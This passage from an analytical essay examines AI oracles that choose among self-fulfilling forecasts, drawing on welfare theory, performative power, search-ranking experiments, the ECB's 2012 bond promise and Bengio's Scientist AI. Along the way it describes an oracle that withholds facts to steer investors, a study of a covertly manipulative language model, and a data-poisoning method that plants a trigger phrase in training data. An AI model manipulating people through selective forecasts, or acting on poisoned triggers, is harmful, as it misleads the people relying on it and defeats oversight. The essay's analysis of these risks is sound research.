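*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) considers cases in which a speaker persuades someone of a claim the speaker believes to be true and justified, while knowing other accurate information that might complicate matters. The oracle fits this description especially well, because it knows that a forecast of 0.1 would also have come true and that the startup's chance would be 0.4 if it said nothing. An investor would surely want to hear both facts before putting money in. If the oracle withholds them because they might spoil the outcome, the truth of its forecast is a poor defence.

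### Publishing the rule

The natural remedy is to tell everyone that the oracle picks the best self-fulfilling forecast and how it measures "best". Bělohrad's objection would then be much weaker, because the oracle's purpose would be public.

King and Mertens argue that anyone who deliberately uses a self-fulfilling forecast depends on other people not realising that it was made to bring about the outcome. Once everyone knows this, in their view, the forecast no longer works as a prediction and becomes a step towards shaping the future.

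King and Mertens are right about Ben in the chain. He paid because he believed a false forecast that Carla wouldn't. If he had known that the predictor gives whichever forecast makes the most groups safe, he could have worked out that Carla would pay and kept his money. But in the triangle, where all three players are neighbours, telling the players this rule does no harm. Ann hears that she and Ben will cooperate, and she knows that the predictor chose this forecast because it leaves the group better off. Each of them still does best by paying as long as the other pays. King and Mertens might say that the predictor is now making a recommendation. That seems fair, and it describes more accurately what the predictor was doing all along, although people who wanted a machine that only answers questions no longer have one.

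So publication removes influence that depended on ignorance and leaves influence that people have reason to accept. The founder's case involves both kinds. Her investors also do better if they all invest than if they all hold back, at least if success pays well enough. But some will have less trust in a forecast of 0.9 when they learn that the oracle always looks for the most hopeful number it can defend, and on her curve even a small loss of trust makes the hopeful forecasts false.

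Publishing the welfare rule makes bleak forecasts more damaging. Investors who know the rule can infer from a forecast of 0.1 that the oracle searched for a better self-fulfilling forecast and found none, which gives them even more reason to leave. If they didn't know the rule, they would know only that 0.1 might be one of several forecasts that would have come true.

Publishing the rule therefore changes the reaction map that the rule relies on. If engineers measure people's reactions to the oracle while the rule is secret and then publish it, the fixed points may change. They would have to measure the reactions with the rule public, and again whenever they changed W.

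The best evidence on how much disclosure matters comes from a harsher setting, in which a language model secretly pursued a harmful objective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had 488 people seek advice from such a model. Some of them used an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted towards the model's objective 78% less than those of people without the interface, and they rated the advice as more biased and less actionable. People might react less sharply to an oracle whose published aim is their own welfare, but a much smaller loss of influence would be enough to remove the founder's hopeful forecasts.

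How engineers disclose the rule also matters. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried an early version of the interface and found that short labels attached to the model's messages got the most attention. Hardly anyone used a side panel with a full account of the model's tactics, which people found overwhelming. Earlier research they cite also found that disclosure can backfire, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. A selection rule on a web page is much more like the panel than the labels. If few investors read it, the hopeful forecast will probably still come true, but most investors will be just as mistaken about what 0.9 means.

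## Whose welfare, and measured how

Engineers who publish a welfare rule also have to publish its measure of welfare, W, and people will ask why they chose it. So far W has usually been the founder's chance of success, which few people besides the founder would accept as a full measure of welfare. Her investors also have a stake, and its size depends on the forecast they hear.

### Success and losses give opposite answers

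Suppose the investors stake 1 unit if the oracle announces 0.1 and 10 units if it announces 0.9, and lose the whole stake if the startup fails. After a forecast of 0.1, the startup fails 90% of the time, so their expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. After a forecast of 0.9, it fails 10% of the time, so their expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. An oracle that maximises the chance of success therefore announces 0.9. One that minimises the investors' expected loss announces 0.1, which saves them 0.1 units on average but lowers the founder's chance of success by 80 percentage points.

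Minimising losses is a crude way to look after investors, because it ignores what they gain. If success paid them a profit of even 2% on their stake, they would do better on balance after 0.9. But people who worry about safety often prefer to measure only harm. Heitzig notes that one proposed way to break ties between self-fulfilling forecasts is to prefer the one with the lower predicted probability of harm. Someone then has to define harm, and in the founder's case the definition alone can reverse the choice:

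| What counts as harm to investors | After 0.1 | After 0.9 | Oracle announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing any money | 90% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Chance of losing more than 5 units | 0% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Expected share of the stake lost | 90% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Expected amount lost | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The top two rows both measure a probability of harm and differ only in how large a loss has to be before it counts.

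### Who counts, and how far ahead

The startup also affects people who never see the forecast. Suppose its success would make workers at an older firm 10 units worse off now and customers 20 units better off ten years from now. If W counts only the workers, the oracle announces 0.1. If W also counts customers and gives later benefits the same weight as present ones, the oracle announces 0.9.

Economists often discount later benefits. At 5% a year, the customers' 20 units are worth about 12.3 today, so the oracle still announces 0.9. At 8% they are worth about 9.3, less than the workers lose, so it announces 0.1. The designers can't learn which discount rate is right from a record of past forecasts, however long and accurate it is.

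### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

Even if designers agree on who counts, they need a way to combine people's gains and losses. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding them up. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with little mathematics.

The theorem starts from *expected utility theory*, in which each outcome has a utility number and a risky prospect is worth the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The numbers come from choices between gambles. For example, failure might be set at 0 and great success at 1. If modest success for certain is exactly as good for the founder as a 70% chance of great success and a 30% chance of failure, then modest success has a utility of 0.7.

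Harsanyi's theorem has two premises:

- Expected utility theory holds both for how good prospects are for each person and for how good they are overall.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this *ex-ante Pareto*.

If both premises are true, we can choose utility scales for the individuals so that one prospect is better than another exactly when it has a higher sum of everyone's utilities.

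A case with two founders shows where the adding comes from. In one plan, the oracle tosses a coin and gives both founders a hopeful forecast on heads and both a bleak one on tails. In another plan, the coin decides which one of them gets the hopeful forecast. Each founder has a 50% chance of a hopeful forecast under either plan, so if each cares only about her own company, ex-ante Pareto makes the plans equally good. Writing W for the overall value of each outcome, we get

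½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(only the first) + ½W(only the second)

If we set W(neither) to zero, the value of helping both founders equals the value of helping only the first plus the value of helping only the second.

A critic who cares about equality may prefer the plan that treats the founders alike, even though it gives neither of them a better chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the Pareto principle for certain outcomes and reject it for risky prospects.

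The theorem also leaves open how much weight each person's utility gets. Suppose the founder's utility is 1 if she succeeds and 0 if she fails, investors lose 1 unit of utility for each unit of money they lose, and we again ignore their profits. W then has the form

W = v × (chance of success) − (investors' expected loss)

where v is the weight on the founder's success. The forecast of 0.1 scores 0.1v − 0.9, and 0.9 scores 0.9v − 1.0, so the oracle announces 0.9 if v is more than 1/8 and 0.1 if it is less. Both choices are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem.

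Designers could fix the weights with a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But then they need to compare one person's well-being with another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several ways to measure it, and each rests on an assumption. Some health economists ask how many years in a given state are as good as one year in good health, which assumes that a life's value is the sum of the value of its years. Another method counts the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice. If the founder notices finer differences than her investors do, the same improvement in circumstances counts for more when she receives it than when they do.

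Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities need not be amounts of well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has all 10 units and the other has none, it is about 3.2. A W that adds up such utilities gives priority to people who are worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem still matters, because it ties our attitude to inequality to our attitude to risk. If W uses square roots to compare distributions of well-being among people, it must also use them to compare one person's gambles.

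That affects the choice of forecast. Suppose an investor has 10 units of money and her well-being equals her wealth. After a forecast of 0.9, shares are expensive, so she stakes all 10 units and gets back 12 if the startup succeeds. After a forecast of 0.1, shares are cheap, so she stakes 1 unit and gets back 15 if it succeeds. Her expected wealth is 10.8 after the 0.9 forecast and 10.5 after the 0.1 forecast. But the expected square root of her wealth is about 3.12 after the 0.9 forecast and 3.19 after the 0.1 forecast, because the 0.9 forecast carries a 10% risk that she loses everything. If W counts only her interests, an oracle that adds up well-being announces 0.9, and one that gives priority to the worse off by using the square root announces 0.1.

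### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It might seem easier to ask people to rank the self-fulfilling forecasts and combine their rankings, with no measurement of well-being. Suppose we ask three people:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cautious investor | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rival | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The investor likes the startup but dreads the large stakes that follow a forecast of 0.9. The rival wants the founder to fail, but if she is going to succeed, he wants to be sure of it so that he can leave the market in time.

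Two of the three people prefer 0.9 to 0.8, two prefer 0.8 to 0.1, and two prefer 0.1 to 0.9. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle in which each forecast loses to another. If the oracle compares two forecasts and then compares the winner with the third, any of the three can win, depending on which pair it compares first.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that better voting rules can't fully escape this kind of trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states the result, if there are more than two alternatives, no procedure for combining individual rankings meets all five of these conditions:

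- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.
- The overall ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.

So designers can't promise a W that uses only people's rankings and meets all five conditions for every set of rankings. Some cases can still be settled. If everyone ranks 0.9 first, they agree on which forecast to choose. If the oracle discards 0.8 as unstable, only two forecasts remain and the theorem no longer applies. Majority voting then selects 0.1, because the investor and the rival vote for it.

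Designers can also drop one of Arrow's assumptions. If every person had a favourite forecast and liked the others less the further they were from it, majority voting among these three people would not cycle. The rival breaks that pattern because he prefers both extremes to the middle. Designers could instead take into account how strongly people feel, which Arrow excluded because he saw no meaningful way to compare one person's strength of preference with another's. Harsanyi's sum uses this information, but it brings back the problem of choosing v.

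Any W also leaves out considerations that are not about welfare. Sen used *welfarism* to mean the view that a state of affairs should be judged only by people's utilities. Investors might think they have a right to know that the oracle chose the forecast for its effects, even if knowing would make them worse off, but a welfarist W gives that right no weight of its own.

### The optimizer's curse

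Even if the designers have settled on W, the oracle still has to estimate it for each forecast. When the oracle picks the forecast with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and measured this bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that if estimates are right on average, the average estimate for the winner, the option with the highest estimate, can't be below its average true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the best option's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value. In practice, the winner's average estimate is usually above its average true value.

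How far above depends on how many options there are. If they are all equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, choosing the highest estimate overstates the winner by these amounts:

| Number of options | Average overstatement, in standard deviations of one estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overstatement is largest when the options are equally good. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected this in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation.) The overstatement also shrinks if the errors tend to go in the same direction. For example, an oracle that overrates the economy may overrate every forecast's outcome by a similar amount.

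The founder example has only two stable fixed points, so the curse is mild. If W is her chance of success, their true values differ by 80 percentage points, and an oracle whose estimates are typically off by five points will almost never choose the wrong one. If W is investors' losses, the true values are 0.9 and 1.0. With independent errors and a standard deviation of 0.1, the oracle picks the wrong forecast about 24% of the time and understates the resulting loss by about 0.04 on average. When two forecasts are nearly equal on a measure, estimation errors can easily determine which one the oracle chooses.

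The more answers an oracle compares, the more it tends to overrate the effects of the one it chooses. An oracle that may also choose the sentences around its number, or suggest which question the founder should ask, could compare thousands of answers. If 1,000 answers are equally good, the one it chooses looks more than three standard deviations better than it is. Designers can limit the problem by fixing the question and the wording before the oracle compares any forecasts.

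Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a *prior*, a judgment made before the analysis of what the value is likely to be, and giving noisy estimates less weight. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from, which is hard to answer for the oracle. Suppose the oracle estimates that announcing 0.9 would produce a 90% chance of success, but it has never announced 0.9 to anyone. If it uses the baseline of 0.4 as its prior and weights the two figures equally, its corrected estimate is 0.65. Then 0.9 is no longer a true forecast by the oracle's own estimate, so the welfare rule forbids announcing it.

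### Measures that need less agreement

Defenders of the welfare rule can reply that designers don't need a complete theory of welfare. Designers could let the oracle choose only where one self-fulfilling forecast is better for everyone, or only to avoid a catastrophe named in advance. Most people could accept either limit without agreeing on v, a discount rate or the value of equality.

The collective risk game is a good case for a *Pareto-only* rule, which lets the oracle reject a forecast if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. When Ann, Ben and Carla are all neighbours, each does better under a forecast that two will cooperate than under one of universal defection. Even if Ann is one of the two who pay, she gets a certain 70 instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is better for her unless she is strongly risk-seeking. The same holds for a fully connected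 group of any size in the model of Góis and colleagues, as long as the fraction of the endowment that cooperating costs is smaller than the probability of disaster.

But the rule doesn't determine who ends up worse off. In the triangle, it leaves three self-fulfilling forecasts. In the group of 100 people, it eliminates one and leaves about 10²⁹. The predictor could choose among the remaining forecasts by lottery, which in the triangle would give each player an expected payoff of 80.

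In larger and more varied groups, a Pareto-only rule rarely settles the choice. Suppose each person independently has a 90% chance of being better off under the first of two forecasts. Everyone in a group of ten would benefit from it about 35% of the time, and everyone in a group of 100 about 0.003% of the time. Real interests aren't independent, so depositors at one bank may well agree. But a single loser is enough to block the choice, and many people in markets gain when others lose.

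Unanimity can also be misleading. Suppose that if the oracle announces 0.9, an investor and a sceptic will make an even-money bet of 10 units on the startup. The investor puts its chance of success at 90% and expects to gain 8 units. The sceptic puts it at 30% and expects to gain 4. Both want the oracle to announce 0.9, but at least one of them is wrong. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) therefore also requires that some shared set of beliefs would justify everyone's preference, and for this bet there is none. *Common-taste Pareto*, discussed in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), respects unanimity only if people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes, so it also disregards this agreement.

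The problem affects Harsanyi's sum as well. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) explain that when people differ in both tastes and beliefs, it becomes impossible to combine their preferences while respecting every unanimous preference, and they say that restricting the Pareto principle makes it possible again. An oracle could avoid the difficulty by judging everyone's prospects with its own probabilities. If 0.9 is a true forecast, the sceptic should expect to lose 8 units, so the agreement disappears. But people then have to accept the oracle's view of what is good for them even where they think its forecast is wrong.

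A *catastrophe-only* measure avoids most of these disputes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* similarly relies on a harmful event that designers specify in advance. If the event is a bank's collapse, an oracle choosing between a 10% and a 90% forecast of a run would announce 10%, even if speculators would profit from the collapse.

The measure still needs a threshold. Suppose the founder runs a laboratory, and her success would add one in a million to the chance of a named disaster. An oracle that minimised that chance would announce 0.1, ruining her prospects to lower the risk by 0.8 in a million. Designers could make it ignore differences smaller than one in 10,000, but in picking that number they would be deciding how much ordinary benefit to give up for a small reduction in risk. The oracle would also have to estimate very small probabilities well enough to tell which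 side of the threshold a forecast falls on.

Applied to the cases so far, the two narrow measures often leave the choice open:

| Choice | Pareto-only | Catastrophe-only |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation or defection in the triangle | Rejects defection, doesn't say who pays | Rejects defection if the group's disaster is named |
| 0.1 or 0.9, counting only a founder and investors who profit from success | 0.9 | No choice |
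| 0.1 or 0.9, counting a rival too | No choice | No choice |
| Which ten of 20 founders hear a hopeful forecast | No choice | No choice |
| 10% or 90% chance of a bank run | 10%, unless someone who counts would profit from a run | 10%, if a collapse is named |

The Pareto-only rule avoids weighing one person against another, but in both the founder's case and the bank's, its answer depends on whose welfare counts. The catastrophe-only measure settles few choices, though some may be the most important. Where neither measure settles the choice, the oracle could withhold its forecast, which would leave the founder with a 40% chance of success. Her rival would object if the alternative was a forecast of 10%, and the founder would object if it was 90%.

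## Who holds the power to choose

The company that runs the oracle decides whether it stays silent, even though either the founder or her rival loses out if it does. How much the company can decide depends mainly on how many people listen to the oracle.

Investors who never read the forecast have the same effect as investors who don't believe it. If only a share s of investors read it, the founder's reaction curve is s times as steep as the original, whose slope never exceeds about 1.33. A second self-fulfilling forecast requires a slope of at least 1 somewhere, so an honest oracle that reaches fewer than three quarters of investors has only one forecast it can give. If it reaches a tenth of them, that forecast is 0.39, almost the same as the baseline.

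The company suddenly gains the power to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts once nearly all the investors read its forecast. It can gain this power without seeking it, just by forecasting well enough that everyone reads what it publishes.

### Measuring the power to steer

Morgenstern saw in 1928 that a monopoly forecast has stronger effects than one of several competing forecasts, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned the idea into a measure of how far a firm can change what happens to the people it deals with:

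P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over every u in U

U is the set of people affected, and F is the set of changes the firm could make, such as a new algorithm. For each person u, z(u) describes what happens now, and z_f(u) describes what would happen if the firm made the change f. The formula gives the largest average distance between the two that any change in F could produce ("sup" means, roughly, the maximum).

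For an oracle that serves many startups like the founder's, let z be a startup's chance of success, and suppose the oracle now gives its lowest true forecast. Its performative power depends on its audience and on whether it has to be honest:

| Share of investors who read the forecast | Oracle may announce any number | Oracle may announce only true forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| One in ten | 0.07 | 0 |

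An honesty rule constrains an oracle least when its influence is greatest. It removes all of the small oracle's power but only about a seventeenth of the large one's.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from the data it has, much as a small trader has to accept the market price. A firm with a lot of performative power can gain by changing people's behaviour. In their example, a video platform rewards creators for being consistent, which makes their audiences easier to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, similarly warns that powerful firms can steer populations towards the outcomes that pay them best.

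The first real measurement came from web search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. A central question was how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without Google's cooperation. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results just before the page appeared, and 85 volunteers used it between September 2023 and January 2024. It recorded the positions of the results people clicked but not their search terms. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

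Swapping the top two results cut the original top result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving that result to third place reduced its share by 27 percentage points. On the 3.2% of searches where Google showed a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it dropped one place and had ads and boxes above it, compared with when it kept its place and had none above it.

The experiment also came close to finding several self-fulfilling rankings. Under every arrangement, whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average, so an algorithm that learned from those clicks would have found evidence for any of the orders the researchers tried. Relevance still had some effect, because Google's own first choice drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

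Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a hypothetical shopping site to show what such figures mean for a business. Suppose 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two positions. If demotion would remove about 53% of the clicks it gets in those positions, Google controls 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic.

These numbers come from search pages of three years ago, and the researchers had contacted the volunteers personally. Choosing a link is also a much smaller decision than funding a company. An investor might think harder before following an oracle, but an oracle that gives a single number leaves the investor no other forecast to choose.

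### Forecasts that move prices

Investors have long treated Warren Buffett as an oracle. When his company, Berkshire Hathaway, buys a stock, other investors take the purchase as a forecast and buy the stock too. If Berkshire pays $30 a share and the price rises to $33, the forecast has helped to make itself true. But if the business then earns less than people hoped, the price falls back, so whether the forecast was self-fulfilling depends on when someone checks it. An AI oracle predicting a company's share price next month could have several forecasts that would come true, while one predicting the company's earnings over ten years might have only one.

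A sensible forecast by the same investor can also defeat itself. Suppose Buffett warns that private equity, which means investing in companies that are not traded on a stock exchange, will earn poor returns. A fund with enough money for five investments that would return 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 0% earns 10% on average. If the warning leads some clients to leave, and the fund can then afford only the best three investments, its average return rises to 15%.

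An oracle in this position can't choose between true forecasts, since a self-defeating reaction allows at most one, but it still has power over where the money goes. Its announcement will depend on its owner's goals. An owner who wants a reputation for accuracy might say nothing about private equity. One who cares about the whole economy might publish the warning and accept looking foolish, because the money that left the fund can do more good elsewhere.

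An owner who wants to get rich has an easier task. Suppose the oracle could truthfully forecast either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance that the founder succeeds. A security that pays $1 if the founder succeeds might be worth about 40 cents before the forecast, 90 cents after the higher one, and 10 cents after the lower one. Anyone who knows which forecast is coming can make about 50 cents by buying before the higher one, or about 30 cents by selling short (betting on a fall) before the lower one.

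If the oracle's owner also trades, it can place its bet first and choose the forecast afterwards. Publishing the welfare rule helps a little, because traders who can estimate the founder's curve will expect 0.9 and bid the price up in advance, which leaves less for the owner to gain. But the owner probably has the best estimate of the curve, and it also controls the announcement date.

### The European Central Bank in 2012

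Public bodies sometimes choose between self-fulfilling outcomes on purpose. The best-known case is a promise the European Central Bank (ECB) made during the euro-area debt crisis.

Governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones. If lenders expect repayment, they buy the new bonds, and the government can repay the old ones. If they expect a default, they don't buy, and a government with a lot of debt falling due may default as a result. Lenders who are worried but still willing to lend demand higher interest. According to the NBER's *Quantifying the Impact of ECB Policies during the Debt Crisis*, bond yields in Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain rose from around 2% in 2009 to between 7% and 20% in 2011.

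On 26 July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told investors in London that, within its mandate, the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". He added, "And believe me, it will be enough" (Draghi, 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*). BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012) reported that day that the yield on Spain's ten-year bonds had fallen back to 7% after hitting a record 7.6%.

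Draghi announced on 2 August that the bank might buy government bonds, and the terms followed on 6 September. Under the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012), the bank would concentrate on bonds maturing in one to three years and would set no advance limit on its purchases. It would help only governments that had accepted a European rescue programme with strict conditions, and would stop if they broke those conditions.

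At the ECB press conference that day, Draghi explained the programme in almost the same terms as the founder's example. He said large parts of the euro area were in a "bad equilibrium", where expectations could fulfil themselves, and that this justified intervening to break them. He added that bad policy had put countries in that equilibrium, so a purchase programme without reforms wouldn't work.

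In *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014) estimated the effects of the three announcements from changes in bond yields on the day of each announcement and the day after, controlling for surprises in 151 kinds of economic news. Yields on two-year Italian and Spanish bonds fell by about two percentage points in total, and ten-year yields fell by about one. German and French yields hardly moved. Yields did not rebound over longer windows of up to five days. Two of the three economists worked at the ECB. No government had asked for the programme by then, and the ECB still had not used it in June 2016.

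#### Why a promise can work without being used

The ECB changed the reaction map rather than picking between two equally available forecasts. Suppose a wealthy fund publicly promises the founder enough support to keep her chance of success at 0.85 or higher, whatever the forecast. A forecast of 0.1 is now false because the fund would raise her chance to 0.85, and a forecast of 0.8 is false because her chance can't be that low. The only forecast that still comes true is 0.9. Once investors hear it, her chance is 0.9 without the fund's help, so the fund pays nothing.

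A promise of 0.7 would fail because investors could settle on a forecast of 0.7, which would come true, and the fund would have to pay. The promise has to be above the tipping point of 0.8, and people have to believe that the fund can afford it. That is a good reason for a central bank, which can create money, to avoid naming a limit. If an oracle only announces 0.9 and a few investors doubt it, the forecast fails, and the oracle has no money to make up the difference.

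#### Was there a bad equilibrium at all?

Economists disagree about how much of the crisis was self-fulfilling. On one side, the Minneapolis Fed's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in Sovereign Debt Markets* argues that fear of default and high interest rates fed each other, since economic fundamentals changed little between 2010 and 2012 while interest rates shot up.

Bocola and Dovis (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, looked for evidence of such a crisis in the maturity of Italy's debt. A government that fears lenders will suddenly refuse to lend should sell longer-term bonds, so that less debt falls due at once. During the crisis, the average maturity of Italy's debt instead fell substantially. After allowing for the rising price of long-term borrowing, Bocola and Dovis attributed only 13% of Italy's extra interest cost between 2008 and 2012, on average, to fear of such a refusal.

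They also calculated how far Italian rates would have fallen if the ECB had removed that fear and done nothing else. Rates actually fell further, which they take as a sign that investors had started to expect bailouts. The equivalent for the founder would be her chance rising to 0.97 after the fund's promise. Before the promise, a forecast of 0.97 would not have come true, so the fund must be giving her something as well as calming her investors.

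Their 13% estimate depends on a model in which governments manage the timing of their debts in one particular way. They say it leaves out other self-fulfilling mechanisms, including a slower spiral in which high interest rates add to a government's debt until the debt justifies the rates. So the estimate doesn't refute the Minneapolis account, which describes a slower mechanism of that kind. But it does show how hard it is to tell, even seven years later and with excellent data, whether an institution selected a better equilibrium or paid for a better outcome. An oracle's operators would face the same question about every forecast they believed had led to a better outcome.

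#### What held the ECB to account

At the September press conference, a journalist asked Draghi what gave him the democratic legitimacy to declare the euro irreversible. He answered that preserving the euro fell within the ECB's mandate. Others objected that the ECB was about to finance governments, which the EU treaties forbid. Draghi replied that the ban covers bonds bought directly from governments, and that the ECB would buy only from investors who already held them. One member of the bank's governing council voted against the programme.

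Germany's constitutional court referred the dispute to the European Court of Justice, its first referral to that court (Hinarejos, 2015). In June 2015 the European Court of Justice upheld the programme. It gave the ECB "broad discretion" because the bank has to make technical choices and "undertake forecasts and complex assessments" (European Court of Justice, 2015). A year later the German court rejected the challenge. The German court allowed Germany's central bank to take part only if purchases were limited in volume and not announced in advance, according to Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court finds OMT programme complies with treaties* (2016).

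A company that runs an oracle differs from the ECB, which had a mandate it hadn't written, committed itself to act, and could be taken to court by people who objected. But the court review was limited, because the judges deferred to the bank on exactly the kind of forecast in question here, and the final ruling came nearly four years after the London speech, long after the yields had moved. A court could be just as slow to review an oracle's choice of forecast, ruling only after the founder's company had succeeded or closed.

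### Do competing forecasters disperse the power?

The obvious way to limit a forecaster's power is to add a competitor. Hardt and colleagues found that in a simple market model, two firms offering identical services are enough to reduce performative power to zero, because a user whom one firm tries to steer can freely switch to the other.

The founder can't protect herself by switching oracles, because the forecast that affects her is the one her investors read. The investors have a reason not to switch either, since each wants to know what the others will do, and the most useful forecast for that is the one the others are reading. An oracle with a larger audience is therefore more useful to investors than an equally accurate one with a smaller audience, so a small lead could grow into a monopoly.

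Suppose competition survives anyway, and two honest oracles each reach half of the investors. Both are forecasting the same startup, so they can both be right only if they announce the same number, which still has to be 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. Whichever oracle announces first therefore chooses for both. Whether it announces 0.9 or 0.1, the only true forecast left for the other is that same number.

If two competing oracles give their forecasts at the same moment, one 0.9 and the other 0.1, the founder's chance is 0.5 and both forecasts are badly wrong. If both oracles then retrain on the same outcomes, both will forecast 0.5 next time. Their forecasts will then fall together towards 0.1, as a single oracle's would. With competition, no single company chooses the forecast, but the founder doesn't get a better one.

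A market can also look more competitive than it is. Ten companies might each run an advice service used by a tenth of the investors. If all ten services now forecast 0.1, each has a performative power of only 0.085 on its own. But if they all run on the same AI model, the model's developer can change what every investor hears with one update, so its power is 0.85. To get the right answer from the formula, an investigator would have to include the developer's possible updates in F, not just each service's. The developer has less power if the services adjust the model's answers with their own data and judgment, so the investigator would also need to test how often their forecasts move together.

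Some power also lies with the people whose data the forecasters use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about a group that plants a signal, such as an unusual phrase, in a share α of the training data and always pairs it with the label it wants. If the signal occurs naturally with frequency ξ, a model that learns the data perfectly will give the desired label to at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

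of the cases that carry it. Suppose founders who supply 1% of an oracle's records all use a phrase that otherwise appears in one startup in 10,000, and they all report success. The oracle will then predict success for about 99% of the startups that use the phrase. Where forecasts fulfil themselves, the prediction brings in real money. Organised founders could use this to resist a company that treats them badly, but a small ring of insiders could use it just as easily to take funding from everyone else.

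### When nobody chooses

An oracle that refuses to choose because of these dangers still affects what happens, and it leaves the choice to somebody or something else. If the founder's oracle starts at the baseline and only corrects itself, it ends at 0.1. If the ECB had kept quiet in 2012, Spain's borrowing costs would have depended on what frightened lenders thought other frightened lenders would do.

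Forbidding an oracle to choose is also open to abuse, because the developer would in effect be letting the least scrupulous forecaster choose instead. Suppose the rival pays another forecaster to tell half the investors, as early as possible, that the founder has a 10% chance. If a careful oracle serves the other half and takes that forecast as given, its only true answer is 10%, and giving that answer makes the rival's forecast come true.

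The case for refusing is stronger across many decisions. Suppose an oracle answers 1,000 questions, and each has one true forecast that suits workers at older firms and another that suits their new competitors. If accidents of history settle each question independently, like a coin toss, the workers will almost always lose between 450 and 550 times. If a single welfare measure settles them all and gives the workers slightly too little weight, they could lose all 1,000. This contrast depends on the accidents being independent. If every oracle starts from the same gloomy baseline, or runs on the same model, historical accidents will also tilt the outcomes in one direction.

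It also matters whether the people who lose can find out why. Critics of the ECB could sue because they knew who had made the choice, when, and under which legal powers. A founder who is given a 0.1 chance of success and then fails sees that the forecast was right, but has no way to see that the predictor chose it.

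## Choosing outside the predictor by published criteria

The founder could find out who chose her forecast, and why, if an ordinary program made the choice by written rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design, the Scientist AI, has two parts. A *predictor* only estimates probabilities, and a *scaffold*, the program around it, decides which estimates people see. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation behind the design, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In November 2026 its researchers were still building the system.

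### Training without feedback from consequences

The first safeguard is *consequence-invariant training*. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of records and score it on how well it accounts for them. Training must not reward, penalise or rank a predictor for what its answers cause, or for what anyone expects or wants them to cause. This rule also applies to choosing between saved versions of the predictor, so a company would break it by keeping whichever version's customers did best.

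The predictor can still learn about the consequences of forecasts. A later training run may include a record that investors heard a forecast of 0.9 and the startup then succeeded. The predictor has to account for that event like any other, and its score doesn't depend on whether the success was desirable.

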